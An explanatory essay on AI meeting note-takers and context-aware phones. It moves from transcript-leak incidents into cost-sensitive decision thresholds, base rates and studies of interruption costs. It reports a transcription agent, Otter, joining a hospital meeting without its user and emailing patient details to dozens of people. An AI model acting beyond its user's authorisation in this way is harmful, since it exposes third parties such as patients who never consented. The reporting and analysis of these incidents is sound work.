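AI note-takers join a video meeting, transcribe it and often email the result to everyone invited. *Your meeting ended but the AI kept listening* (Corrons, 2026) explains that many of these tools keep transcribing until the last person leaves. In effect, the software treats the meeting as ongoing while anyone is connected, which is usually good enough but fails when some people stay behind to talk about those who have left.

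In February 2025, three representatives of Marathon Engineering dismissed Lindsay Waninger, an environmental scientist at the company, on a video call. An administrator had switched on a note-taker made by Fireflies.ai. According to the complaint Waninger later filed, the others began to discuss her replacement after she left the call, and one of them hoped for "a relatively strapping young man". Fireflies then emailed her a link to the transcript, which included that remark. She sued for sex discrimination in New Jersey in August 2026. The Employer Handbook's *That Time an AI Note-Taker* (2026) stresses that these are her allegations and that no court has decided whether they are true.

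In a similar, earlier case in September 2024, Alex Bilzerian, an engineer, had a Zoom meeting with investors and later received a transcript from Otter.ai, another note-taking service. It included the investors talking about their firm's "strategic failures and cooked metrics" after he had logged off. He says in The Washington Post's *AI assistants are blabbing our embarrassing work secrets* (2024) that this made him abandon the deal. Fortune (2024) quotes another man whose wife had just been in a meeting about a grant. Some of her colleagues stayed on afterward to talk privately, and everyone received the notes.

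Otter replied to Bilzerian that users have full control over who receives a transcript and can turn automatic sharing off. Parker Poe's *Your AI Notetaker Is Still Listening* (2026) likewise observes that Fireflies had done what someone configured it to do. The Ohio Employer Law Blog (2026) blames the tools, which do not understand when a sensitive conversation is "socially 'over'". Both descriptions are accurate. The settings did allow the email, but whoever chose them was probably thinking of the meeting, not the talk afterwards.

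A note-taker could avoid this mistake by sending each person only the part of the meeting that he or she attended. It would not need to infer when the meeting had ended socially, because Waninger's departure was a clear event on the call, unlike ambiguous cues in a meeting room such as a coat or a half-finished goodbye. Hatim Rahman, who studies AI and work at Northwestern University, told The Washington Post that users could reasonably assume the software already worked this way. The newspaper also describes a less drastic option, which is to prompt the organiser to decide whether someone who left early should still get everything. Zoom's default at the time was to send summaries only to the host.

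A conversation can also turn private in the middle of a meeting. Isaac Naor, a software designer, told The Washington Post that he had received an Otter transcript containing remarks another participant made about him while she was muted. Otter's meeting bot records only the call's audio, so it would not have captured them. But when a user starts a recording by hand, Otter records directly from the computer's microphone. Muting herself on Zoom kept the remarks private from the others on the call but had no effect on Otter.

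At an Ontario hospital, the AI transcription tool Otter did not detect that a physician no longer belonged at a meeting. He had left the hospital in June 2023, but his personal email address stayed on the invitation list for a regular discussion of liver patients. In September 2024 he installed Otter on his own device and gave it access to his calendar. Otter joined the next online discussion without him, according to Scassa, in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*. Carters' *Provincial Regulator Weighs in on AI Transcription Tools After Hospital Privacy Breach* (2026) dates the meeting to 23 September. Otter then sent details about the patients to dozens of current and former employees, according to Hannay (2025), in *AI bot recorded doctors' meeting*. The hospital had never approved the tool, according to the commissioner's letter, which the AI Incident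 Database reproduces. The calendar entry matched a real meeting, but it was no longer evidence that the physician should attend.

These errors harmed different people. The patients in Ontario were not at the meeting and could not have objected to the recording. In the Waninger and Bilzerian cases, the error embarrassed the people who had stayed on the call and gave useful information to the person who had left. Waninger might otherwise never have learned of the remark on which her case partly rests.

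Much of the response has come from customers and courts. Stoller (2026) reports that some employers now give hosts a "kill switch" to stop recording when the conversation turns sensitive. UC Today's *When the Meeting Ended, Otter Kept Listening* (2026) reports that three American universities have banned another note-taker, Read AI, from their Zoom and Teams meetings. The outlet also reported in May 2026 that Microsoft, Zoom and Google were tightening their controls on meeting bots.

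In a separate set of lawsuits, people who were not Otter customers accused the company of recording them without consent. According to Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026), the court held that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper because it had used the conversations for its own commercial purposes. That reasoning covers what Otter did with the recordings, but not when a note-taker should stop.

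### Why the silent errors go unreported

In nearly all of these cases the device acted, by calling, speaking, setting off fireworks or sending an email. The cases probably overrepresent intrusions, because other people witness an intrusion and can report it. The phone alarm that stopped a New York Philharmonic concert in 2012 became international news. When a phone wrongly silences a call from a school, one parent is left with a missed call and may not know why the phone didn't ring.

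Uneven press coverage can greatly distort the record of these errors. Suppose that in one year a type of phone rings 100 times when it should have stayed quiet, and silences 1,000 calls that its owners wanted. If the press reports one in 10 of the intrusions and one in 1,000 of the silenced calls, it will publish ten stories about intrusions and one about a silenced call. Intrusions will then look ten times as common as wrongful silences, when they are a tenth as common. Correcting the count would require both reporting rates, which nobody knows.

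Successful interventions get attention too. 9to5Mac's report on Bonnaroo lists several cases in which Crash Detection brought help after real accidents. A crash in which the phone didn't call for help is much less likely to appear in such a list, because the victim may not have known that it should have.

Many intrusions also stay hidden. Naor was too uncomfortable to tell his colleague what he had read, and most recordings of talk after a meeting probably go unread. Reported incidents are often hard to verify. Carleton College warned its staff about Otter after a faculty member reported an incident, but could not reproduce exactly what had happened. Incident databases have the same limits. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 811* covers both Otter's and Zoom's assistants in a single entry, and its description uses "reportedly" and "allegedly", so the number of entries is a poor measure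 of the number of events.

The dispatch centres' figures are better evidence than news stories because a centre can count every call it receives, but they cover only the occasions when a phone called. To measure how often phones miss crashes, researchers would have to start with police or hospital records of severe crashes and find out how many of the victims' phones had not called for help. To measure how often phones wrongly mute calls, a phone could list the calls it had silenced, and its owner could mark that evening which ones she would have wanted to hear.

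## How costs and base rates set the threshold for restraint

To decide when a phone should go quiet, a designer has to put a cost on each kind of error as well as count how often it happens. One ringtone during a eulogy may do more harm than dozens of missed calls. Given the two costs and the probability that the phone is in a sensitive setting, the designer can work out the better action with a few lines of algebra.

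### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a phone receives a call and estimates a probability *p* that its owner is at a funeral. Let C_FN be the cost of ringing at a funeral (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of muting an ordinary call (a false positive). Assume for now that correct actions cost nothing.

Ringing does harm only if there is a funeral, so its expected cost, meaning the average over many calls with the same evidence, is p × C_FN. Muting does harm only if there is no funeral, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. The phone should mute when ringing has the higher expected cost:

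p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives

p × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP

and dividing by the sum of the costs gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the phone should act on whichever situation is more likely. If ringing at a funeral is nine times as bad as muting an ordinary call, the threshold is 10%. Only the ratio matters, so the designer can measure the harm in pounds, minutes or arbitrary points.

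Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) gave the general version of this rule and pointed out that it can be best to act as if one thing is true when another is more probable. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because fraud would cost it so much. Researchers now use the rule widely. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it to whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal order of allocation, and *PRISM* (2026) applies it to whether an assistant should offer help.

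Correct actions often have costs too. A phone that rightly stays silent at a funeral still makes its owner miss the call. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), a study of detecting an irregular heartbeat, gives a fuller formula that replaces the cost of each error with how much more it costs than the correct action in the same situation. Suppose a missed call costs 20 wherever the owner is, and a ringtone at a funeral costs 200. Ringing at the funeral is then only 180 worse than muting, so the threshold for muting rises from 20/220, or 9.1%, to 20/200, or 10%.

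That is a small change, but for an urgent call the fuller formula can reverse the decision. If a hospital is calling and missing the call would cost 300 whether or not the user is at a funeral, ringing is better even during the service, so no probability of a funeral justifies muting. The short formula would set the threshold at 60% and mute the call whenever the estimated probability of a funeral was above that.

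Elkan traces such mistakes to measuring costs from different starting points. The cost table for a well-known dataset of German loan applicants assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, but the bank has the same cash after either refusal. He recommends comparing every outcome with the agent's position before the decision.

### A call at a funeral

This example uses illustrative costs of 200 for ringing at a funeral and 1 for wrongly muting an ordinary call. To keep the arithmetic short, it again assigns no cost to correct actions, so the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%.

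The phone also needs a value for *p*. Suppose its owner spends one waking hour in 4,000 at funerals, roughly one hour-long service every eight months, and calls are equally likely at any waking hour. Without sensor data, the odds that a call comes during a funeral are 1 to 3,999. The phone then detects a church, quiet and no movement, a combination 50 times more likely at a funeral than at other times. By Bayes' rule, the odds become 50 to 3,999, a probability of about 1.2%, which is high enough that the phone should mute.

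| How much likelier the cues are at a funeral | Cost of wrongly muting | Probability of a funeral | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 1 | 1.2% | 0.5% | Mute |
| 10 times | 1 | 0.25% | 0.5% | Ring |
| 50 times | 20 | 1.2% | 9.1% | Ring |

Of 81 calls that arrive with the evidence in the first row, about 80 are ordinary and one comes at a funeral. Muting all of them costs 80, and letting them all ring costs 200. The weaker cues in the second row give about 400 ordinary calls for each one at a funeral, so muting costs 400 and ringing still costs 200. In the third row, muting costs 80 × 20, or 1,600.

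The same calculation can be done as one multiplication. The phone should mute if the odds before any cue, multiplied by the strength of the cues and the ratio of the costs, are above 1. The first row gives 1/3,999 × 50 × 200, or about 2.5. Base rates and costs are therefore interchangeable, as Ling and Sheng (2008) note in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*. Learning that funerals are twice as common should change the phone's behaviour as much as deciding that ringing at them is twice as bad.

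Cues that are 50 times likelier during a funeral can still leave a funeral improbable, but people and software can both mistake them for near certainty. A funeral detector trained on recordings of which half are funerals will report about 98% for the cues in the first row. That figure is right for the training recordings but far too high for daily life. Elkan proves a correction formula, which amounts to replacing the training odds of 1 to 1 with the real odds of 1 to 3,999 and lowers the 98% to 1.2%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) presents it as a practical advantage of calibrated classifiers that their users know how to adjust the threshold when the base rate or the costs change.

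The correction assumes that funerals and ordinary occasions each produce the same cues in the training data as in real life. It will give wrong results if the training recordings of ordinary occasions came mostly from kitchens and offices, but the phone's owner spends two evenings a week at choir practice in a church.

Base rates also differ greatly between people. An undertaker who attends two hour-long services a week spends about one waking hour in 56, or 1.8%, at a funeral. That is above the 0.5% threshold before the phone has sensed anything, so the phone would stay silent in the supermarket unless the cues counted strongly against a funeral. The cost of 1 for a missed call is probably too low for him, since the caller may be a newly bereaved family. Raising that cost to 20 raises the threshold to 9.1%. His phone then rings in the supermarket, but it still mutes when the cues are 50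 times as likely at a funeral as elsewhere, because they raise the probability to 48%.

### Why most silenced calls can be ordinary ones

About 80 of every 81 times the phone in the first row mutes itself, it does so by mistake, but muting still does less harm overall than not muting. A designer who looked only at the number of errors would remove the muting feature.

Biologists have found the same pattern in the body's defences. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse (2005), in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, imagines an impala that hears a noise behind a bush. It uses 300 kilocalories if it runs and loses 300,000 if it stays and there is a lion. It should run whenever the chance of a lion is above one in 1,000, and at that threshold 999 of every 1,000 flights are unnecessary. He calls this the smoke detector principle, because people put up with many needless alarms from a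 smoke detector that may one day wake them in a fire. Nesse's false alarms are needless flights, so in the phone example they correspond to needless silences, not unwanted ringing.

The figure of 999 applies only to noises at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to be lions, so a smaller share of all flights is needless. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, overlooks this when he says that a 1% threshold means 99% of responses will be false alarms.

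Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, extend the argument to human judgement. They propose that where one kind of mistake was repeatedly more harmful during human evolution, selection favoured a bias towards the less harmful one, even if that meant more mistakes overall. For example, wrongly trusting a man's commitment would have harmed a woman more than wrongly doubting it. In a survey of 217 students, women rated men's avoidance of commitment at 4.52 on a seven-point scale, and men rated it at 3.96. The difference fits the theory, but it doesn't show that this selection pressure caused it, and the men may have rated their own sex too favourably.

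But a cautious action does not require a distorted belief. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, imagine a man who will approach a woman if he thinks there is at least a 1% chance that she is interested. If he knows that 2% of women are, he will approach every woman he meets and be wrong 98% of the time, even though his beliefs are accurate. Similarly, the phone should estimate a 1.2% chance of a funeral and mute itself anyway. If its designer inflated the estimate to 60% to make it mute, other features would also use the false figure, including one that decides whether to call an ambulance after a fall.

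The comparison with smoke detectors implies that an agent should sometimes lean towards action rather than restraint. A false alarm is less harmful than a missed fire. Similarly, for a phone that can call an ambulance automatically, an unnecessary call is less harmful than failing to call when someone needs help.

The analogy with evolved defences also fails because the impala suffers the consequences of both kinds of error, while a phone's errors affect other people. Mourners hear the ringtone when the phone fails to stay silent, and the owner and the caller are affected when it wrongly silences a call. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns that a decision-maker may favour one error for selfish reasons, for instance because the people overseeing it notice the other error more. A phone maker that hears about every ringtone at a funeral but almost no silenced calls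 has a reason to set C_FN too high.

Selection also had many generations to tune an animal's defences to recurring costs, whereas the error costs a phone uses may come from one designer's guess. Even evolved defences go wrong with unfamiliar cues, as in Nesse's example of heart failure. The failing heart lowers blood pressure, and the kidneys respond by retaining fluid, which makes the condition worse. In the past, low pressure usually meant dehydration, for which retaining fluid was the right response. Crash Detection failed in a similar way on the ski slopes, having had no chance to adapt to skiers.

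The simple rule also gives every needless response the same cost. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, a study of animals that listen to other species' warnings, relaxes this assumption for cases where repeated flight runs down an animal's energy. Likewise, missing five calls in a row from a school is more than five times as bad for a parent as missing one. Small costs can add up even when each stays the same. Nesse suspects that bans on parking beside fire hydrants may waste more than they save, since the chance that firefighters will need a particular hydrant on a given day is below one in 100,000.

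### Moving the threshold or improving the sensor

A designer can reduce how often a phone rings at funerals by making it mute on weaker evidence or by giving it better evidence. Signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a 1966 textbook, separates these two changes. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues explain the theory in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (2015) with a commuter who looks at the sky and decides whether to cycle or drive. Some skies look the same whether or not rain follows, so the commuter has to choose how grey the sky must be before taking the car. The best cut-off depends on how similar the sky looks before rain and before dry weather, how often it rains, and how good or bad each outcome is.

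Theorists call the ability to tell the two kinds of sky apart *sensitivity*. The usual index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two kinds of signal, measured in standard deviations. Moving the cut-off does not change d′.

Suppose the phone combines its cues into a single funeral score. Scores for ordinary calls and calls at funerals follow bell curves of equal width, and a basic sensor separates their averages by two standard deviations. With the costs and base rate of the first funeral example, the best cut-off is the score that is 20 times as likely at a funeral as on an ordinary call, because the odds against a funeral (about 4,000 to 1) divided by the cost ratio (200) are about 20. The table shows the results for 4,000 calls, one of them at a funeral.

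| Phone | Chance of muting at the funeral | Ordinary calls muted | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic sensor (d′ = 2), best cut-off | 31% | 25 | 163 |
| Basic sensor, lower cut-off | 69% | 268 | 330 |
| Better sensor (d′ = 3), best cut-off | 69% | 25 | 87 |

Lowering the cut-off and using the better sensor each raise the chance of muting at the funeral from 31% to 69%. But lowering the cut-off also silences ten times as many ordinary calls, which raises the phone's error cost above the 200 for a phone that never mutes itself. The better sensor silences no additional ordinary calls. The threshold stays at 0.5% for both sensors, but the better one more often puts the probability well above or below it.

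Nesse underrates the benefit of distinguishing dangerous cues from harmless ones more accurately. In one of his examples, missing a danger costs 1,000 times as much as responding, and one cue in ten signals a real danger. He calculates that raising d′ from 2 to 4 cuts false alarms from 89% to 65% of all responses, and says this improves things "only a little". He also says that the animal would still respond to the same share of harmless cues, but his 65% figure is possible only if that share falls from 91% to about 21%. Most of the animal's responses would still be false alarms, but it could ignore most harmless cues. In his 2018 article, he more accurately says that more information can reduce false alarms without making the animal less safe.

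### Whether language models apply the rule

A phone's programmer can write the threshold into the code. An assistant built on a language model may instead have to weigh the costs from a written description, and small models do this badly. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on cases such as a student who might drop out. Each model was told what each error would cost and asked for a probability and a choice between acting and holding back. The costs implied thresholds from 9% to 91%. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they had just reported.

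The models also changed their probability estimates when the researchers added costs to the same evidence. This is an error, because how embarrassing a ringtone would be at a funeral has no bearing on whether a funeral is taking place. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped the larger models considerably. After training on worked calculations, three of the six models had error rates below 2% when the costs were worded in a familiar way, but higher rates when the wording was unfamiliar. Yamin and colleagues describe earlier tests in which frontier models were imperfect but fairly coherent. None of their own cases had a threshold as low as 0.5%, so a model could do well on them and still handle the funeral call badly.

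Models that are not told the costs of errors still apply a threshold for acting, and it varies from model to model. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and let them either act on it or hand the decision to a person. GPT-5-mini handed over half of its decisions when the stated accuracy was about 53%, whereas the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Two other models tended to hand decisions over even when the prediction was almost certain to be right. Model size did not predict the threshold, so a designer who replaces one model with another may change it without knowing.

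Yamin and colleagues also replaced one or both costs in some cases with an irrelevant sentence. These cases have no threshold, so the right answer is to point out what is missing. When answering directly, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to at least 93% for five of the six models. However, identifying a missing cost does not determine what a phone should do with an incoming call.

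### When the costs or the base rate are unknown

The designer can first check whether the missing number matters. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) proves that a wrong probability does no harm unless a threshold lies between the estimate and the truth. If the phone estimates 3% when the real figure is 1.2%, it mutes either way because both are above the threshold. If ringing at a funeral is 200 times as bad as missing a call, and the cues are 50 times as likely at a funeral as elsewhere, muting is better at any base rate above about one in 10,000. At a base rate of one in 4,000, muting is better as long as ringing at a funeral is more than 80 times as bad as missing a call. Many designers could judge whether it is, even if they could not defend the exact figure of 200. The kidney study similarly reports its results for seven cost ratios, from 0.1 to 9.

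If the answer does change within the plausible range, decision theorists have rules that need less information. *Minimax* picks the option whose worst case is least bad. If the base rate is unknown, the worst cases are that every call comes at a funeral and that none does. The minimax cut-off makes the phone's expected cost the same in both. A phone with this cut-off and the basic sensor mutes about 75% of ordinary calls. At the real rate of one funeral in 4,000 calls, guarding against the all-funeral case in this way has an expected cost of about 3,000 per 4,000 calls, which is 15 times that of never muting.

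Minimax also depends on which disasters the designer thinks of. If the caller might be a dying parent, the worst case becomes a missed call, and under minimax the phone should always ring. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) makes a similar objection to the precautionary principle. Taken literally, he argues, it "leads in no direction at all", because action and inaction both carry risks.

An option's regret is how much more it costs than the best option would have, and the *minimax regret* choice is the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose the probability of a funeral is 1.2%, and a missed call costs anything from 0, for spam, to 4. Ringing has an expected cost of about 2.5 and muting costs up to about 4, so the minimax choice, which depends only on the worst cases, is to ring. But ringing costs about 2.5 more than muting if the call is spam, while muting costs only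 about 1.5 more than ringing if the call is worth 4, so the minimax regret choice is to mute.

This rule is less pessimistic than minimax, but it still depends on the ends of the range. If the designer raises the top of the range from 4 to 6, the largest regret from muting becomes about 3.5, and the phone should ring. Neither rule depends on how common calls worth 6 are.

A designer can also cap one error rate and reduce the other as far as the cap allows. *CrisisFake* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-written text on posts about disasters, sets some of its thresholds at the cut-off that catches the most AI text while keeping false positives under a limit. If the phone's designer lets it mute at most 1% of ordinary calls, the phone with the basic sensor silences 40 of 4,000 and has a 37% chance of muting at the funeral. Its expected cost is 166, close to the lowest possible 163.

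That result is partly due to luck. A 5% cap, a familiar figure from scientific testing, silences 200 ordinary calls and brings the total error cost to 272, which is worse than never muting. Kaivanto and Kwon (2015), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch*, object to the 5% convention in policy because it ignores the costs of the errors. Any cap still implies a ratio between those costs, even if nobody has calculated it. For this phone, the 1% cap makes sense if ringing at a funeral is about 280 times as bad as a missed call, and the 5% cap makes sense if it is about 1,100 times as bad.

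If the designer knows the costs but doubts the phone's probabilities, they can also try different cut-offs on past cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Ling and Sheng note that the software then only has to rank cases correctly. But this works poorly when one error is rare and very costly. In one test in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a wrong automatic action cost 100 times as much as a human review. A cut-off fitted to past data cost 0.90 per case on new data, against 0.59 for the formula's cut-off, because the fitted one was based on only a few errors. An owner's call history would give the phone about one funeral in every 4,000 calls to learn from.

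## What each error costs and who pays for it

In the funeral example, a ringtone was 200 times as bad as a missed call only because 200 was a convenient figure. A designer who wants a better figure has to study people. Some researchers have asked people what they would pay to avoid an interruption, and others have watched people use faulty software or recorded which calls they answered. Nearly all of these studies look at the device's owner, although most of the people who hear a phone ring at a funeral do not own it.

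### Putting a price on an interruption

*Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (Horvitz and Apacible, 2003) measures the cost of an interruption as the dollars a user would pay to avoid it. The user names an amount for each kind of interruption in each of several states, such as giving a presentation or working alone. Software estimates the probability of each state from the keyboard, calendar, camera and microphone, then multiplies each probability by the matching amount and adds the results to get the expected cost.

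Suppose a woman would pay $1 to avoid a phone call while working alone and $20 to avoid one during a presentation. If the software estimates a 10% chance that she is presenting and a 90% chance that she is working alone, the expected cost of interrupting her is $2.90. The software should put the call through only if delaying it would cost her more. *Considering Costs of Interruption and Deferral in Routing Interpersonal Communications*, by Horvitz, Apacible and colleagues, describes a prototype that makes this comparison for each call. Because both errors are measured in dollars, the ratio of their costs gives the threshold directly.

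Horvitz and Apacible built a tool to estimate the cost of interrupting someone, because few people want to price every moment of their day. A camera filmed each volunteer's office over the shoulder for five hours. The volunteer then watched the film, marked each stretch as having a high, medium or low cost of interruption, and could set a dollar value for each level. The software learned to predict the level from the sensor data. Its predictions were correct for 73% of the test moments for one volunteer and 64% for another. Always guessing each person's most common level would have been correct for 53% and 37%.

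Those scores are probably too high. The researchers cut the film into two-second pieces and picked the test pieces at random, so most of them came within seconds of a piece the software had trained on. The first volunteer's level changed only 202 times in more than 9,000 pieces, so neighboring pieces usually had the same level. When the researchers tested one volunteer's model on the other, accuracy fell to 28% and 32%, worse than always guessing the most common level.

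Another weakness of the prices is that nobody paid them. Horvitz and Apacible report that users were comfortable naming sums, but someone who comfortably says $20 might not pay it. An alternative is to ask people during the day how interruptible they are, as Horvitz, Koch and Apacible did with BusyBody. People then answer closer to the moment they are judging, but each question is another interruption. Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso (2011), in *Using Decision-Theoretic Experience Sampling to Build Personalized Mobile Phone Interruption Models*, had a phone ask about its volume setting only when it estimated that a question would disturb its owner little. The phone caused fewer embarrassing interruptions and learned its owner's preferences more accurately.

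More than twenty years after the first dollar prices, some designs for personal agents still don't include figures. *Time and Space* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent might decide whether to remind its user of something, such as an unpaid train ticket. The agent speaks if the deadline is near, the matter is still open, and the expected value of acting is greater than the cost of interrupting. The paper leaves both the value and the cost "unspecified", but suggests estimating the cost from the channel and the user's recent responsiveness.

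Responsiveness can mislead an agent about whether to interrupt someone just when an interruption would do serious harm. If a mourner answers six messages in the car park, interrupting her will seem to do little harm as she walks into the church.

### Which error users mind more

In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) asked people about software errors after they had experienced them, whereas prices reflect what people expect to mind. Participants used an email assistant that highlighted sentences asking for a meeting and offered to put the meeting in the calendar. A false positive was a highlight on a sentence such as "Yesterday's meeting was good", and a false negative was a request that the assistant failed to highlight.

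The first study, with 150 people, tested ways to prepare users for mistakes. The second recruited 400 people, 325 of whom passed the attention checks, and compared two versions of the assistant. Both versions were right about 10 of 20 emails, but they made different mistakes.

| | Version that avoided false negatives | Version that avoided false positives | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
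| False positives | 8 | 2 | |
| False negatives | 2 | 8 | |
| Acceptance (7-point scale) | 5.65 | 5.12 | About 0.4 |
| Perceived accuracy (11-point scale) | 7.09 | 5.75 | About 0.6 |

Kocielnik and colleagues had expected users to mind missed meeting requests less than needless highlights, in line with a common belief among designers that users forgive errors they don't see. They found the opposite, and suggest that the work of recovering from each error explains it. A user can ignore a needless highlight, but after a missed request she has to read the email more carefully and enter the meeting by hand.

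If people judged each version by the total cost of its errors, the result means that eight false positives and two false negatives cost less than two false positives and eight false negatives. That implies a false negative cost more than a false positive, but the result doesn't show how much more, since the ratio could be 1.1 or 50.

The two groups also had different workloads. The version that caught five requests and missed eight must have handled 13 emails with real requests, and the other only seven. Users of the first version therefore had nearly twice as many meetings to arrange, which may partly explain their lower rating.

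Kocielnik and colleagues limit their advice to passive, low-stakes systems that leave the final decision to the user, so the result doesn't show that an agent should generally prefer to act. People in a church can't ignore a ringtone as easily as a user can ignore a highlighted sentence, and the phone's owner can only silence it and apologise.

How much harm an error does also depends on what the system does with its guess. Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015), in *How Good is 85%?*, surveyed 50 people about imaginary systems, including a home alarm that recognises the household and reacts to strangers. One version of the alarm texts the owner, and the other calls the police. The researchers assigned 24 of the 50 people to judge both versions at 16 combinations of precision and recall. A "positive" is a detected stranger, so low precision means many false alarms and low recall means many missed intruders.

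Kay and colleagues used the answers to estimate how much weight people put on precision, from 0 (only recall matters) to 1 (only precision matters). The weight was 0.42 when the alarm sent a text and 0.53 when it called the police, an estimated difference of 0.12 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.22). In their model, people would accept a 1.4% relative drop in precision for a 1% relative gain in recall if the alarm sent a text, but only a 0.9% drop if it called the police.

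This is a surprisingly small change, given how much more trouble a needless police visit causes than a needless text. One possible reason is that calling the police makes both errors worse, because a false alarm causes more trouble and failing to detect a real burglar means that help doesn't come. The estimate is also rough. The other 26 people in the survey judged the texting version too, and their weight on precision was 0.30, about as far from the first group's 0.42 as the police version was.

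### Different people and different callers

People can also disagree about how serious the same error is in the same kind of setting. Khalil and Connelly (2005), in *Improving Cell Phone Awareness by Using Calendar Information*, gave students handheld computers that simulated phones, to use for five working days. Each morning the students entered their plans in the calendar and chose a phone setting for each activity. Ten students completed the study, and the devices simulated 340 calls in all.

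Individual students made predictable choices for 89% of their activities, but they often differed from one another. For meetings, they chose the normal setting 25 times, quiet 23, off six and loud twice. They agreed more about classes, choosing off 29 times, quiet 18 and loud once. The disagreement about meetings may be smaller than it looks, because each student defined "normal", and at least one had made it the same as quiet.

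One student said that the embarrassment of a phone ringing in a meeting was worse than missing a call. Setting a threshold requires this comparison, but the calls in the study were simulated, and Khalil and Connelly told the students to treat them as anonymous, so missing one had almost no consequences. The researchers acknowledge that people might feel differently about real calls.

Real calls have callers, and who is calling turns out to matter more than anything about the setting. Grandhi, Laws and colleagues (2008), in *The Importance of "who" and "what" in Interruption Management*, lent people a phone for a week that took their own SIM card and asked a few questions after each call. The 38 people whose data they used received 1,201 calls. In 834 cases the person deliberately answered or ignored the call and named at least one influence on the decision. The caller's identity influenced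 87.4% of these decisions. The place, activity and people nearby influenced 43%, and the person's state of mind influenced 34.9%. (The abstract swaps the last two figures, but the results and the chart agree on this order.)

Settings still matter. When people ignored a call, the setting was the only influence 23% of the time, compared with 6% when they answered. Grandhi and colleagues couldn't count the calls that went straight to voicemail because someone had switched the phone off, perhaps on the way into a lecture. The setting had the most influence in those cases, because it led people to rule out answering before anyone called.

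The study also found that people were unhappy about 52% of the calls they had missed by accident, and for most of these they wished the phone had alerted them. This suggests that needlessly silencing a call does little harm roughly half the time, and that a designer who treats every missed call as equally harmful will be wrong about most of them.

Identifying the caller can make a large difference to the phone's decision. Suppose the phone estimates a 1.2% chance that its owner is at a funeral, where a ring would cost 200. Ringing then has an expected cost of 2.4. Suppose also that 95% of calls cost 1 to miss and the other 5%, from close family or a child's school, cost 50. The average missed call then costs 3.45, so a phone that can't identify callers should let every call ring. A phone that can identify them can mute the 95% and ring for the rest, which cuts the expected cost by more than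 half, to about 1.1 per call, with the same estimate of the chance of a funeral.

Caller identity can also be incomplete. In an invented example from Cheng and colleagues, an agent declines a call from an unknown number because nothing in its records connects the caller to anyone the user cares about. The example also includes a mother who has recently been in hospital. A call from a hospital ward could easily come from an unknown number, and it would be among the most harmful to miss.

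### What the mourners would pay

A user who puts a price on an interruption is usually thinking of how it affects her. An interruption during a funeral mostly harms other people. Economists call harm to people who had no part in the decision an external cost.

Suppose the owner of a phone would pay 20 to avoid the embarrassment of it ringing at a funeral, and each of 60 other mourners would pay 3 to avoid the ring. The total is 200, as in the earlier example. Missing the call would cost the owner 1 and the caller 4, because the caller needs an answer that day.

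| Whose costs the phone counts | Ringing at the funeral | Missing an ordinary call | Threshold | Action at a 1.2% chance of a funeral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's | 20 | 1 | 4.8% | Ring |
| The owner's and the mourners' | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | Mute |
| The owner's, the mourners' and the caller's | 200 | 5 | 2.4% | Ring |

The sensor estimate is the same in every row, so the phone's behaviour depends only on whom the designer asked. Asking more people doesn't always make the phone more likely to stay silent.

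Embarrassment makes owners take some account of the people around them. Over three weeks, Toch, Chassidim and Hatuka (2020), in *Can you Turn it Off?*, asked 50 people how much a phone call would disturb others wherever they were, and collected answers for 1,912 locations. The expected disturbance depended strongly on whether participants saw the place as public or private, even after the researchers allowed for the number of people present. A designer therefore can't estimate disturbance by multiplying a fixed annoyance by a head count, as the table does. In the paper's example, a call may disturb people in a lecture hall and at a busy house party very differently, even if the crowds are the same size.

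But the study defines disturbance as what the person in control of the phone thinks others will feel, and it did not survey those others. Most of its participants were in their twenties and came from one university's population. The owner's embarrassment is also an unreliable measure of the harm to others, because it depends on being found out. If a phone rings in a pile of coats at the back of the church, its owner can go unidentified, but the mourners miss just as much of the eulogy.

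Researchers can ask bystanders directly. *Prototyping and Sampling Experience to Evaluate Ubiquitous Computing Privacy* (Iachello, Truong and colleagues, 2006) presents a way to survey people in everyday situations and applies it to the conversation partners of people who carried an audio-recording device. A phone maker could similarly ask people who had recently been to a funeral how they felt about a ringtone, and build a typical answer into the phone. That answer would be an average across funerals, so it might not match the wishes of the people at a particular one.

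Marti and Schmandt (2005), in *Giving the Caller the Finger*, tried to collect those wishes at the moment of the call. In their system at the MIT Media Lab, everyone wears a small radio sensor near the neck and a ring on one finger. The sensors infer who is talking with whom from how people take turns. If two people talk over each other for more than three seconds, their sensors classify them as being in different conversations. When a call arrives, the phone makes the rings of everyone in its owner's conversation vibrate. Anyone can veto the call by touching their ring. If nobody vetoes it within ten seconds, the phone rings aloud.

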